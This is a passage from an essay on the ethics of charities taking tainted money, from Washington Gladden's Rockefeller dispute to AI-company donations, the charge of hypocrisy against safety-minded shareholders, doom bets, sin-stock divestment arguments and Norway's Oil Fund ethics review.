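At the Board's annual meeting in Seattle that September, Gladden now focused on solicitation, proposing that its officers "should not invite nor solicit" donations from people who had made their money by "morally indefensible or socially injurious" methods. A Portland newspaper printed much of his speech the next day under the headline *Will Not Refuse Tainted Money* (1905). Gladden accepted that a church could not trace every coin in the collection plate, and said that gifts made quietly, without any wish for recognition, could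 do no harm. But he thought a gift that the giver wanted the Board to acknowledge in public was different, because it represented the giver, and that a rich man who only wanted to do good could always give in secret. Gladden also pointed out that the Board would never ask a big gambler or a liquor seller for money, so it could not claim that drawing a line was impossible.

The audience applauded him warmly and then voted to set the proposal aside without deciding on it, with only ten members standing to oppose this. They also set aside a rival motion that endorsed the Board's own policy. Earlier that year, 164 members had written in favor of keeping the gift and 25 in favor of returning it. The Board kept the money. According to The Conversation, it later reached a tacit agreement not to take gifts from people as controversial as Rockefeller.

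### Which of Gladden's arguments hold up

Gladden said early in the dispute that the money did not rightfully belong to Rockefeller. If so, it belonged to the people Rockefeller had ruined. Returning it to him, as Dudley demanded, would have left him $100,000 richer without helping them. Harvard handled a similar problem better. It had accepted donations from Jeffrey Epstein, who was convicted of sex offences involving a minor, and it promised to give what was left to groups that support victims of sexual assault.

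The Board's past is also awkward for anyone who thinks the trouble lay in the money. In 1879 a Connecticut merchant, Asa Otis, left the Board $1 million, twice its annual budget. Libson found that Otis owed his wealth largely to slavery. His trading company in Richmond, Virginia, depended on the slave economy and owned eight slaves in 1830. Most Congregationalists strongly opposed slavery, yet nobody objected to the bequest. They may just have been inconsistent. But Otis was dead and the Board did not name him when it officially acknowledged the money, whereas Rockefeller was alive, notorious and still president of Standard Oil, at least in name. These differences matter far more if the danger is what a gift does for the giver than if it is in the money itself.

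Gladden's better arguments were about how the gift would harm the Board and help Rockefeller. One is that a public gift can launder the donor's reputation. A church that thanks an oil magnate lends him some of its good name, which he cannot easily get by other means. Museums can do the same by displaying a donor's name. The Guggenheim, the Tate and Britain's National Portrait Gallery seem to have had this in mind when they stopped taking money from the Sackler family, after allegations about its part in marketing opioids to patients who did not need them.

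A gift can also discourage criticism of the donor, even if the donor never asks for silence. Gladden said in Seattle that after certain large gifts arrived, nobody commented any longer on where Rockefeller's wealth came from. He also worried about free speech in churches and universities that took such money.

The third danger is that a charity may come to depend on one rich donor. Gladden wanted the Board to raise the money from ordinary churchgoers instead. This was optimistic, as the Board was in debt and its churches had not been generous.

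These arguments apply even if the money is clean. They would apply to a gift from an honest oil company if the charity's job was to judge oil companies. They also allow for compromise, since a charity can refuse to put up a plaque or limit how much it takes from one donor. No such compromise is possible if the money itself is unclean.

Refusing gifts can also have unwelcome effects on donors. Libson reports that the dispute convinced Rockefeller he needed more control over his giving, which helped push him towards setting up foundations. Conley thinks the publicity around this and similar disputes also led companies to set up what became public relations departments. If charities refuse AI money on principle, some donors may likewise run their own programmes, as Anthropic plans to do with its Public Benefit Fund. Those donors would then answer to no independent charity.

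### AI money in 2026

Abraham Rowe, who works in effective altruism, described a related worry in *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, written before Anthropic listed. About six months before FTX collapsed, Rowe had drafted but never published a post raising concerns about Carrick Flynn's campaign for the US Congress. Rowe felt then that the money coming into effective altruism was lowering its standards, and felt the same way again while hearing every day about the money that would come from Anthropic.

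Rowe expected Anthropic's money to do good on the whole, and did not think the company was a fraud like FTX, but worried about how the prospect of money affects people before they receive any. Rowe was leaving a job to start a charity, which looked like the most useful option on paper. Yet friends and colleagues kept hinting that it was a mistake to turn down better-paid work and not to move to San Francisco, where the influential people were. When Rowe imagined the tempting jobs without the extra pay or the closeness to power, they lost all their appeal. Many people Rowe knew were spending more time trying to influence Anthropic's staff than working out how to do good.

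One commenter asked for examples of people whom AI money had actually corrupted, and found the usual ones unconvincing. The commenter thought the founders of Mechanize, an AI start-up with roots in effective altruism, had held unusual opinions all along. Another replied that clever people who were corrupted would still have thoughtful reasons for what they did, so the first commenter's standard of proof would miss most cases. This is a fair point, but it also means that almost anyone who takes a job at an AI company could be accused of corruption and be unable to disprove it. Rowe's test is more useful because people can apply it to themselves. A charity could similarly ask whether it would still choose a project if the donor did not care about it.

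Other replies were about the recipients. One reader had noticed more organisations pretending to be interested in effective altruism to get funding. Another thought complaints about too much money were misplaced, because charities working on global poverty and animal welfare were short of funds even at the height of FTX's giving. The reader cited an estimate that effective projects could absorb about $1 trillion. A third said that Anthropic was far worse than FTX because it exposed the whole world to an existential risk. If that is right, the complaint is against Anthropic and the people who help it, and a malaria charity that takes an employee's donation has not helped the company build anything.

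The companies are also making offers to charities that have nothing to do with AI. In *Should Nonprofits Accept Claude Corps Fellows and Other AI Industry Gifts?* (*Stanford Social Innovation Review*, August 2026), Varela asked whether these offers were too good to be true. Anthropic's Claude Corps is a $150 million programme that gives nonprofits AI tools, grants and staff trained to use AI. OpenAI's foundation announced a further $50 million for nonprofits in June. Varela points out that these offers come when charities are especially short of help, partly because the United States has shut down its foreign aid agency.

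By Gladden's standard, a charity should be careful about accepting Claude Corps, since it is named after Anthropic's product. It also creates a dependence that cash doesn't. A food bank given $100,000 in cash can buy a van and owe nothing afterwards. If it instead gets $100,000 worth of staff and software and rebuilds its records around Claude, it may have to start paying Anthropic when the free period ends, or redo the work with another product. However, food banks rarely comment on AI companies, so the companies gain little from their silence. A food bank could reasonably accept the gift as long as it could afford to stop using Claude later.

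An AI safety group is in a different position. Suppose one has a budget of $2 million, of which $1.2 million comes from Anthropic employees. If it publishes a report urging governments to stop Anthropic's next model and those donors leave, it loses 60% of its income and most of its staff. The director could weigh that risk before publishing even if nobody at Anthropic made a threat. If the employees had given only $300,000, the group could survive without them. It could also ask for several years' money in advance, on terms that prevent the donors from taking it back. Promised money puts more pressure on a charity than money it already has. A charity hoping for a share of the Anthropic founders' pledges, which they can revoke, has a reason to stay on good terms with them for years, even if it has received nothing.

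Keeping a donor's name secret solves less of this problem than Gladden thought. It prevents the gift from improving the donor's reputation, but the charity's director may still know who the donor is and be careful not to offend them, while readers of the charity's reports don't know to allow for this. A safety group that takes AI money should therefore say so, even though this gives the donor some credit. Readers also have reason to want to know because the funder has a conflict of interest.

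Gladden wanted charities neither to ask for tainted money nor to accept it, which is harder for AI safety groups than it was for the missionaries. The Board could in principle turn to ordinary churchgoers, whereas much of the money for AI safety already comes from people who own shares in AI companies. For a group that teaches young researchers, taking the money and publishing the amounts may be good enough. A group whose job is to tell the public whether Anthropic's models are safe has a much stronger case for refusing money from Anthropic and its major shareholders, even if they acquired it honestly.

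## Hypocrisy, integrity and what owning shares says

The last of the four charges concerns what shareholders say as well as what they own. A donor who calls AI companies reckless while holding $1 million of their shares looks insincere to many people, even if the donor has given those companies no money and plans to give away all the profit. Some think the donor has no right to criticise the companies, and others doubt that the donor believes the warnings.

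### What hypocrisy costs a critic

Isserow and Klein note in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* that hypocrisy must involve more than a mismatch between words and deeds, because people also change their minds or give in to weakness. A smoker who begs a nephew never to start, and admits to setting a bad example, is not a hypocrite. *Hypocrisy* here means blaming others for breaking a rule one also breaks, without being ready to accept the same blame. Fritz and Miller (2021) argue in *Two Problems of Self-Blame for Accounts of Moral Standing* that someone willing to blame themselves equally for similar faults is plausibly not a hypocrite.

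Many philosophers think that hypocrites lose their *standing* to blame, roughly their right to do so. G. A. Cohen's *Casting the First Stone* (2006) begins with a radio interview in which Israel's ambassador to Britain said that nothing could justify deliberately targeting civilians. Cohen asked who is in a position to condemn terrorists, a separate question from whether terrorism is wrong. He described two ways to silence a critic without denying the accusation. One is "look who's talking", which Goldstein can say when Shapiro complains that he didn't come to the club last night, because Shapiro stayed away twice last week. The other is "you're involved in it yourself", which a killer might say if the dealer who sold him the gun condemned him.

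Neither retort makes the criticism false. Goldstein did stay away, and anyone who went to the club can still complain about it.

R. Jay Wallace argues that hypocrites lose the standing to blame others because they fail to treat them as equals. Everyone has an interest in avoiding blame, which is unpleasant, and people who blame others commit themselves to examining their own conduct too. Hypocrites avoid this scrutiny, and so treat their own interest in avoiding blame as more important than other people's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes sceptics who think that even hypocrites have standing, and notes that "who are you to blame me?" may simply be an evasion. For example, an AI company accused of skipping safety tests might bring up its accuser's shares to avoid discussing the tests.

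Standing matters for blame, but much of what worried shareholders say is a forecast, which doesn't require standing. A shareholder can say that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, just as a doctor who smokes can say that smoking causes cancer. Owning the shares might make the forecast more credible, since shareholders usually have a financial reason to play the danger down. This is less true of people who sell AI, because talking about its dangers also advertises its power.

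### Breaking a rule or profiting when others break it

The Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, gives the example of someone who criticises others for eating animals while ordering a hamburger. A worried shareholder is usually more like a vegetarian who owns shares in a slaughterhouse. The vegetarian gains when other people eat meat but doesn't eat any.

Whether that is hypocritical depends on the rule the shareholder preaches. A donor who says that companies must not release untested models has kept that rule, because the donor releases no models. Someone who wants a law to slow every AI company can consistently own the shares too, just as a rich person can campaign for higher taxes without paying extra before the law changes. But a campaigner who tells people never to fund AI companies and then buys $50,000 of shares in Anthropic's IPO has broken their own rule. Buying the same shares from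 another investor the next day would not have broken that rule, though it would have broken any rule against owning the shares.

Founders are more open to the charge of hypocrisy because they run the business they warn about. Amodei says that building AI too fast is reckless, but leads a company that builds it fast. That would be plain hypocrisy if Amodei held that no company may ever race, but Amodei mostly argues for limits that bind every company. A fairer test is whether Anthropic would obey such limits and whether, until they exist, Amodei accepts blame for Anthropic's part in the race.

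Investors who merely profit could still face Cohen's other retort, especially if they paid for the company's first computers. Todd (2019), in *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame*, argues that critics who are involved in a wrong lose their standing to blame others for it only if their involvement reveals that they aren't committed to the values they appeal to. In his example, Jonas commands guards at a Nazi death camp but secretly opposes the regime and saves as many prisoners as he can. After a rumour of an escape, he has to send someone to check the fence to keep up appearances. He picks Thomas, who he thinks is the most likely to show mercy, but Thomas raises the alarm, and the guards catch and execute the prisoners. Todd thinks Jonas can blame Thomas for obeying his order, though a commander who wanted the prisoners caught could not.

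The same reasoning applies to much lesser wrongs. An investor who opposes reckless AI can still have the standing to condemn it after helping to fund it. But Jonas did everything in his power to save prisoners, and an investor who claims to be like him should be able to point to comparable efforts, such as demanding conditions before investing or spending the profits on safety. Otherwise, the company has good reason to doubt the investor's commitment.

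Critics can also regain their standing. Todd imagines Paul, who abandons his wife and baby at 25 to travel the world but is a devoted father by 45. Paul can blame a young man who does the same, as long as he doesn't pretend he can't understand it. An engineer who leaves an AI company and comes to think the work was wrong could likewise blame former colleagues who stay, but should admit to having once found the same excuses convincing.

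### George and the weapons laboratory

A person can follow every rule they preach and still betray what they care about. Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), which attacks the view that the right act is always the one with the best overall consequences. George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health and small children, cannot find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George objects because he opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a keener chemist who will advance the research faster.

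A utilitarian would find George's choice easy. He should take the job, because his family will have an income and the weapons will be developed more slowly than if the other chemist took it. Williams objected to treating the choice as easy. People build their lives around certain commitments, and opposing these weapons is one of George's. The utilitarian tells him to set it aside because of what another chemist would do, so his conduct depends on that chemist's plans instead of his own convictions. Williams thought that each person is specially responsible for what they themselves do, and that a theory that ignores this cannot explain *integrity*, by which he meant acting from the commitments one most deeply identifies with.

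The utilitarian can reply that the people the weapons might kill don't care who designed them. George's distress counts, but it is small next to their deaths. And if George is committed to stopping these weapons, doing the research slowly would serve that commitment better than refusing. Williams's defenders can answer that opposing chemical weapons normally includes not making them. This answer is persuasive if the other chemist would be only slightly faster, but much harder to accept if George could prevent thousands of deaths.

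A safety researcher who is offered a job at an AI company is in almost exactly George's position. A shareholder has a weaker excuse than George, because George would slow the weapons research by taking the job, whereas buying Nvidia shares on the market does not slow AI development. But the shareholder also gives up less integrity, because an investor can buy shares and forget them for ten years, while George would have to work on the weapons every day. Even so, a person who has spent years trying to prevent an AI catastrophe might find it intolerable to be pleased whenever Nvidia's share price rises.

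### Protest that achieves nothing

Thomas Hill's "Symbolic Protest and Calculated Silence" (1979) defends people who denounce an injustice even though they expect to change nothing. Suppose a tennis club votes to bar Jews, one member resigns in protest, and the club fills her place from its waiting list within a week. On Hill's account, her resignation can still be right. People who care about justice have a reason to dissociate themselves from those who commit serious injustice, because the company they are willing to keep is part of what they stand for.

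A utilitarian would count only the effects of resigning. It might encourage other members to leave or comfort the people the club has barred, and those would be good reasons to resign. If it does neither, then on this view the member only makes herself feel better and gives up a vote that might have helped to reverse the ban. Hill's argument is compatible with some of this, because a real reason to dissociate oneself can still be outweighed by a stronger reason to stay, such as the chance to affect a close vote next month.

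Selling shares resembles leaving the club, since somebody else will own them within seconds. But resigning from a club expresses something partly because being a member did. Nobody can infer a teacher's opinion of AI from the index fund they own, or from a quiet switch to another fund. Hill's argument applies much better to a well-known AI safety donor who is among a company's first investors, because people do infer something from that investment.

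### Wei Dai's refusal

Wei Dai turned down an invitation to join Anthropic's first funding round, which Dai says valued the company at about $1 billion. Dai did not want to encourage another AI lab or signal that Anthropic's leaders were likely to be careful enough. The company had invited several people known for worrying about AI, and Dai suspected that it wanted their implicit endorsement.

Dai considered whether Anthropic might have wanted these investors to oversee it. But they would have invested through a separate legal entity whose manager held the votes, and Dai did not know the manager as someone very concerned about AI risk. Dai accepted that start-ups often arrange investments this way but pointed out that Anthropic could have let the investors vote.

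Dai also gave a reason much like George's, which was to avoid personally taking part in something Dai thought made human extinction more likely. A further reason was to avoid becoming biased in Anthropic's favour.

Dai first spoke publicly about the refusal in 2023, about two years later. Dai's opinion of Amodei's views on safety came from a private document, and discussing it publicly had seemed rude. The silence weakens the refusal as a symbolic protest, because a refusal that nobody hears about only withholds an endorsement. The silence also makes the motive harder to verify. When a reader asked for older evidence that Dai had refused because of the danger, not because the investment looked unrewarding, Dai could offer only the 2023 comment.

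The refusal still gives Dai an advantage over most critics of Anthropic's investors. Some philosophers think that people lack standing to blame others for something they would have done themselves, and call such blame *subjunctive hypocrisy*. Most people who condemn Anthropic's first investors never had the chance to join them, and cannot be sure that they would have said no. Dai did say no, and gave up a large gain. If Dai had invested $100,000, and later share sales had cut the stake to a quarter of its original fraction of the company, it would have been worth about $37.5 million at the IPO price.

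A utilitarian would ask whether the refusal made anyone better off. Jaan Tallinn, who did invest, says that Anthropic would have found the money anyway. Still, the worry about signalling "definitely gave me a pause", Tallinn wrote, and led to a call with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known advocates of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Looking back, Tallinn doesn't think that declining would obviously have made the world better, but accepts that the criticism is fair if one judges policies rather than single acts. By Fritz and Miller's standard, that willingness to accept criticism counts against calling Tallinn a hypocrite.

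One person told Dai that an investor could buy the shares and publicly deny endorsing the company, and warned against a "purity spiral". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that such a denial would work. Habryka thought that companies at least shut critical investors out of later funding rounds, and generally ask them implicitly to keep their criticisms to themselves. Habryka also thought that much of Anthropic's early talent joined because people in AI safety seemed to approve of it, so each endorsement mattered more than the sum invested.

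Habryka offered this as a model of how such situations work and gave no examples of companies punishing an investor. At least two of Anthropic's first investors have spoken out. Moskovitz has called for a slowdown, and Tallinn's published funding priorities have included speed limits on AI and a global off-switch. But both are rich enough not to need an invitation to the next round, and Moskovitz had already given the Anthropic stake away. A less wealthy investor with more to lose might well stay quiet.

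Another critic suggested that Tallinn publish any specific concerns about a company before investing in it, so that engineers thinking of working there would know what to watch for. That seems a good rule for any investor whose endorsement might attract staff. If the company responded by withdrawing its invitation to invest, the investor would also learn how much criticism it tolerates.

### The demand to bet on doom

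Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that people who expect a catastrophe don't bet on one. In a Bloomberg column, Cowen (2023) reported that AI pessimists almost always say they have not changed their investments to match their beliefs. In the Marginal Revolution post *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024), Cowen urged them to consider shorting the market and listed ten replies as mistaken, including that nobody needs money if the world is ending. Cowen answers that prices would fall once people saw that doom might be coming, which would leave time to collect the winnings and spend them.

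Cowen's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026) recommends spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options that are far "out of the money". A put option gives its owner the right to sell an asset at a fixed price. When it is far out of the money, that price is well below today's, so the option is cheap and pays off only in a crash. Cowen argues that bets against the market "reveal your true soul", and suspects that people who worry about AI don't make such bets because, deep down, they expect it to turn out all right.

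In the post, Cowen responds to the journalist Tom Chivers, who thinks AI will most likely boost the economy enormously but might kill everyone. Chivers says shorting would be a terrible idea in the first case and pointless in the second. Cowen replies that many of the bad futures include a frightening period before the end, when put options would make money.

Whether the bet is worth making depends on how likely a visible crash is, which can differ greatly from how likely extinction is. Suppose $5,000 of put options pays $150,000 if the market crashes that year. Someone who thinks a crash has a 2% chance expects to get back $3,000 and should keep the money, while someone who thinks it has a 5% chance expects $7,500 and should buy. A person could put the chance of extinction at 30% and still have reason not to buy, if they expect AI companies to make huge profits until shortly before extinction.

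Yglesias (2026) reports in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* that the investment advice he has had from people in AI safety is mostly optimistic, such as to buy Nvidia or to take a job at Anthropic for the shares. They think that AI will become extremely powerful and that it might then kill everyone, and the first belief matters more for share prices. For an investor, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble. *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* supports their reasoning with a model by the blog Model Thinking, which a 2025 repost reproduces in part. The investor divides money between a safe bond, an AI share and a share in some other business. A higher chance of doom leads the investor to spend more now, but doesn't change how they divide what is left. But the model assumes that average returns and their spread stay the same every year, so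 it leaves out the crash that Cowen wants people to bet on.

Cowen calls purchases of shares "easy bets", because the buyer can be completely wrong about AI and still earn a normal return. This is a fair objection to treating a portfolio as proof of sincerity, since someone who holds Nvidia might expect extinction, a golden age, or another good year for chip sales. Yglesias admits it is a little embarrassing that people worried about AI invest so much like the optimists.

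Interest rates offer a better test. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue on the EA Forum that if people expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high whether they expected it to go well or badly, because people who expect to be much richer, or dead, have less reason to save. Real rates for terms of 30 to 50 years were low when they wrote, so either such AI was further off or the markets were badly wrong. A person sure of the second explanation could bet against long-term bonds. If interest rates rose from 2% to 5%, the value of a promise of $1,000 in 30 years would fall from $552 to $231, assuming no inflation. This bet can pay off without a stock market crash, but only if other investors change their minds in time.

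Cowen's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024) argues that people who think AI will end the world should expect markets to fall first, as events or their own arguments persuade more investors. But investors can come to fear AI and still pay more for AI companies' shares, since the shares pay off if the investors survive. Anthropic's shares rose on their first day of trading, even though the Center for AI Safety had just published its statement criticising the company's risk-taking.

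People can also act on a forecast without trading, by changing careers, giving money away or saving less for retirement, although someone who sees a 20% chance of extinction before they retire still needs a pension for the 80% chance that it doesn't happen. Cowen's 2023 column praised the pessimists who work on making AI safer. Giving up a better-paid career to do that work is surely stronger evidence of belief than buying $5,000 of put options.

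A worried person who followed Cowen's advice would also face the charge of hoping to gain from a disaster. Dai's refusal points to a deeper problem with judging people's beliefs by their bets. Someone who doubts that AI will matter much and someone who thinks it wrong to profit from a dangerous company might both turn down Anthropic's shares, and their portfolios would look the same.

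## What the debates over sin stocks and responsible investing show

Investors refused to own certain shares long before people worried about AI companies. A *sin stock* is a share in a company whose business many investors think immoral, such as tobacco, alcohol or gambling. *Divestment* means selling such shares, or refusing to buy them, on ethical grounds. Philosophers have argued for decades about when owning a share is wrong, and Norway has applied an investment rule based on complicity for about twenty years. Both offer tests that one can apply to AI shares, although the people who devised them were mostly thinking of companies whose harm was easier to see.

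### When it is wrong to buy a share

The simplest rule forbids owning shares in any company that does serious wrong. In *The ethics of investing* (1987), the philosopher William Irvine called this the Evil-Company Principle and rejected it in favor of an "Enablement Principle", as Larmer (1997) recounts in a reply also titled *The Ethics of Investing*. Under Irvine's principle, investors should ask whether many people making the same investment would enable others to do wrong. If it would, Irvine thinks anyone who invests anyway can fairly be accused of wrongdoing.

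Many small orders can together fund a company, so the small size of one order is a poor excuse for placing it. If 90 million people each buy $1,000 of newly issued Anthropic shares, the company has $90 billion to spend, even though each purchase alone pays for almost nothing. Shares bought from another investor are harder to judge, because a crowd of buyers would help the company only by pushing up the share price.

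The principle also has some odd results. Suppose many people bought AI shares and gave all the profits to AI safety work. The companies would find it easier to raise money, so the principle rules out the plan, even if the donations let safety groups do far more good than harm. Now suppose a company that sells poison already has all the money it will ever need. Investors cannot enable it to do anything more, so the principle allows people to own its shares, which many supporters of the simple ban would find hard to accept.

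Bruce Langtry, in *The Ethics of Shareholding*, comes much closer to the simple ban. Langtry concludes that it is wrong to buy shares in a company that persistently behaves badly unless the buyer is able and willing to stop it. The argument has three premises:

1. It is generally wrong to let others carry out a series of wrongs on your behalf if you can prevent this without violating their rights.
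2. A company pursues its mission on behalf of each of its shareholders.
3. A small investor cannot stop the company's wrongs, but can stop the company from committing them on that investor's behalf, by not buying the shares.

The second premise resembles Sandbu's view that managers act for whoever owns the shares, but Langtry says more about its limits. If Alice asks Beryl to buy her a luxury car and Beryl buys a Jaguar, Beryl acts on Alice's behalf, even though Alice never mentioned a Jaguar. But people who appoint an agent normally rule out illegal, immoral or dangerous methods implicitly. If Beryl speeds to deliver Alice's message and causes an accident, she probably did not speed on Alice's behalf. An agent who uses such methods does act on the other person's behalf if everyone involved knows that the usual limits don't apply. A crime boss who sends someone to collect a debt has authorised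 violence if the gang always collects debts that way.

If an engineer at an AI company skips a safety test against company policy, the shareholders can say that the engineer did not do it for them, unless the directors have known for years that staff skip tests and have done nothing about it. But if building very powerful AI is itself wrong, the company does wrong by pursuing its mission, which on Langtry's view it does for every shareholder.

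Langtry argues that a company's board gets its authority from all the shareholders, even if those with 51% of the votes can win every vote. Similarly, a ruling of the High Court carries the authority of the whole court and not only of the judges who agreed with it. On this view, small shareholders in Anthropic can't deny that the board is their agent just because the founders can outvote everyone else. The argument is less convincing for Anthropic than for most companies, because it depends on shareholders electing the directors, and trustees with no financial stake can appoint most of Anthropic's board.

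Langtry allows exceptions when avoiding the shares would be a great burden, which would excuse most people who can't choose their pension. Langtry also allows people to buy a large stake to end the misconduct. Hardly anyone who owns AI shares has a large enough stake to do that, so a donor who buys Nvidia shares to pay for safety work fails Langtry's test, however well they spend the profits.

In a 2001 article, Avery Kolers also treats investing as a kind of participation and discusses when such participation is permissible. Joakim Sandberg, another philosopher, distinguishes between investors who want to keep their hands clean and those who want to make a difference. Many want both. In a survey of ethical investors that Lewis and Mackenzie published in 2000, 69% wanted their investments to be ethically clean and 73% wanted to support companies that do good. But the two aims can conflict,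 because keeping clean hands means selling a bad company's shares, while changing the company may require keeping them in order to vote. Much of the quarrel over AI shares reflects the distinction between these aims, with critics accusing donors of having dirty hands and donors replying that selling would make no difference.

### The puzzle about selling

Even people who only want clean hands face a difficulty, because a seller needs a buyer. The philosopher Steven Cahn turned this into a puzzle in 1987, when campaigners were urging investors to sell shares in companies that did business in South Africa. Gordon and Sadowsky (1989), in *Morally Principled Divestiture?*, set out the argument roughly as follows:

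1. It is immoral to own shares in these companies.
2. It is immoral to entangle someone else in an immoral act.
3. Nobody can sell shares unless somebody buys them.
4. Selling the shares therefore entangles the buyer in something immoral.
5. So it is immoral to sell them.

Daniel Cohen replied that the point of selling is to pressure the South African government, and that selling has no moral value in itself. Gordon and Sadowsky think this does not address the puzzle, which arises only for people who accept the first premise. Those people can agree with Cohen about the goal and still refuse to use immoral means to reach it.

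Kerry Walters challenged the second premise, arguing that if it were wrong to entangle others, someone who had promised to stay in an immoral job until the employer found a replacement could never resign on principle. Gordon and Sadowsky reply that a job can be immoral enough to override the promise. Without a promise, they see no entanglement, because the employer independently decides to hire someone else, whereas a seller directly entangles the buyer.

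This difference is hard to see on a stock exchange. The buyer also decides independently, and would normally have bought the same number of shares from somebody else a moment later. The puzzle is more troubling in private sales, because an early investor who talks a friend into taking over a stake in an AI company has drawn the friend in.

Gordon and Sadowsky mention one possible way out, giving up the shares without selling them. Suppose a company has 1,000 shares and a holder surrenders ten of them for the company to cancel. Another shareholder with 100 shares now owns 10.1% of the company instead of 10%, but nobody new has become an owner, and the holder who surrendered the shares makes no profit. If the holder sold the shares and gave away the profit, a stranger would still own them. If the holder donated them to a charity, the charity would own them.

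This puzzle arises only for people who think that owning the shares is wrong in itself, not for those who merely think the company is dangerous or who sell to remove a conflict of interest.

### How Norway tests for complicity

Norway had to turn arguments like these into a rule because it saves much of its oil money in foreign shares. Its Government Pension Fund Global, or "Oil Fund", is the largest sovereign wealth fund in the world. A committee led by the law professor Hans Petter Graver proposed the fund's original ethical guidelines in the Norwegian government's *The Petroleum Fund*.

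The Graver committee thought Norwegians disagreed too much about ethics to adopt one theory, so it looked for principles that people with different theories could share. It decided that if the fund sells shares, it should do so to avoid complicity in future wrongs, not to punish companies for past ones.

The committee recognised that buying shares is almost never necessary for a company to do wrong. But people can be complicit in a wrong that would have happened without them. Someone who holds the door open for a bank robber is complicit even if the robber could easily have opened it. Merely gaining from a wrong does not make someone complicit, though, as with children whose upbringing is paid for by a parent's robberies.

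The committee thought that shareholders are not in the same position as the robber's children, at least when one can expect the company to commit grossly unethical acts. Unlike the children, who had no choice, shareholders freely form a lasting connection with the company in order to make money from it. However, the committee did not hold investors responsible for acts that they could not have foreseen or that the company could not control. It also required a systematic or causal link between the company's business and the wrong.

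Until November 2025, a five-member Council on Ethics applied these principles and advised Norges Bank, the central bank that manages the fund. Its method depended on what a company was accused of. The guidelines banned certain products, including tobacco and nuclear weapons, so the Council had little to decide once it knew that a company made one. Its hardest question was which of the hundreds of specially made parts in a nuclear weapon should count under the ban.

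Conduct was harder to judge. The Council looked for an "unacceptable risk" that a company was responsible for, or contributed to, serious wrongs such as human rights abuses, severe environmental damage or gross corruption. It began by monitoring the news and receiving tips, then wrote to the company, investigated, and let the company comment on a draft before making a recommendation. Norges Bank could then exclude the company, place it under observation or try to persuade it to change.

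Often the company had only supplied the wrongdoer, such as a government that used the company's surveillance technology against its own people. In these cases, the Council weighed how serious the wrong was against how closely the company was involved. It also asked whether the company had specially adapted its products for the wrongful use. A later committee, led by Ola Mestad, said a company might be involved closely enough if it caused, facilitated or encouraged the wrong, and that a looser connection might be enough if the wrong was especially serious and foreseeable.

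The Council set a high threshold for exclusion. *The Council's activities, 2015–2025* reports that it assessed more than 1,000 cases in that period. Norges Bank excluded 88 companies on its advice and placed 23 under observation. The bank also readmitted 20 excluded companies, which is consistent with a rule that is not meant to punish. According to the Council's *Annual Report 2025*, the fund owned shares in about 7,200 companies at the end of that year, while 115 were excluded on the Council's advice and another 65 because of coal.

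### The review and the AI companies

On November 7, 2025, after a dispute about the fund's investments in companies linked to the war in Gaza, the government suspended the Council's power to recommend exclusion. It also appointed a committee to review the rules. Under the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026), the Council still looks for the same products and conduct, but it only passes its findings to Norges Bank, which decides whether to raise the matter with the company.

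The committee, led by the former central bank governor Svein Gjedrem, reported on October 15, 2026. *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), from the business school NHH, summarises its proposals. Norges Bank would normally try to influence a company first and exclude it only if that failed. The Council would still assess companies but would no longer recommend what to do about them. The fund could also invest in companies that make nuclear weapons, if they are based in allied countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers.

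The nuclear proposal caused the most anger. Fawzi Warsame, who leads the governing Labour Party's youth organisation, objected that "we can't rely on earning money at the risk of wiping out humanity", as Norway's News in English reported in *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026). Critics of AI shareholders make almost exactly the same objection. The proposals now go out for consultation, then the government will form a view and parliament will decide. The interim guidelines remain in force until then.

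AI companies figured in the review mostly because of their size and their customers. When the government announced the review, the pensions news site IPE raised the possibility that the fund would have to sell some of its largest technology holdings. In the Norwegian opinion piece *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?* ("Are we rewarding the bully in the White House?"), Schjerva (2026) argues that the proposals would protect companies such as Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia. Under the proposals, Norges Bank would have to consider whether the fund could remain broadly invested without a company, a consideration Schjerva calls "too big to exclude", and how the company's home country might retaliate. A customer's use of a general-purpose product for serious wrongs would not normally be grounds for excluding the company that sells it.

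Schjerva sees a paradox in this, since the more powerful a company becomes, the harder it is to use the fund's strongest sanction against it. The objection is a good one. If AI companies come to make up half the world's stock market, a fund that has to stay broadly invested could hardly exclude any of the largest, whatever they did, although Norges Bank could still press such a company to change.

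These arguments concern surveillance, privacy and military uses more than the chance that AI escapes human control. The guidelines could in principle cover that too, because they do not require harm to have happened already and they include a general category for "other particularly serious violations of fundamental ethical norms". An AI company could hardly call a catastrophe unforeseeable if its own leaders had warned of one, and its connection to the harm would be clear if its own model caused it. The Council would find it much harder to show that the risk was unacceptable, because it needs reliable information that it can verify, and outsiders have little such information about AI companies.

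### The Gates Foundation and the insurers

Some shareholders have profited from the problems they were fighting, unlike Norway's fund, which does not exist to fight tobacco or weapons. In January 2007 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that the Gates Foundation had spent $218 million on polio and measles immunisation and research, including in the Niger Delta. The foundation had also invested $423 million in Eni, Shell, ExxonMobil, Chevron and Total, the companies responsible for most of the gas flares that polluted the delta's air. By the newspaper's count, at least 41% of the foundation's assets, excluding government securities, were in companies whose conduct conflicted with its charitable goals or social philosophy.

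The foundation already refused to own tobacco shares, but it defended its other investments by arguing that selling them would do little to relieve the suffering the newspaper had described. That may well have been true. The returns also helped to pay for vaccines, but these protected children from polio and did nothing to reduce the smoke. An AI safety donor who spends the profits from AI shares on making AI safer has a better defence, because the money goes towards reducing the danger posed by the companies it came from.

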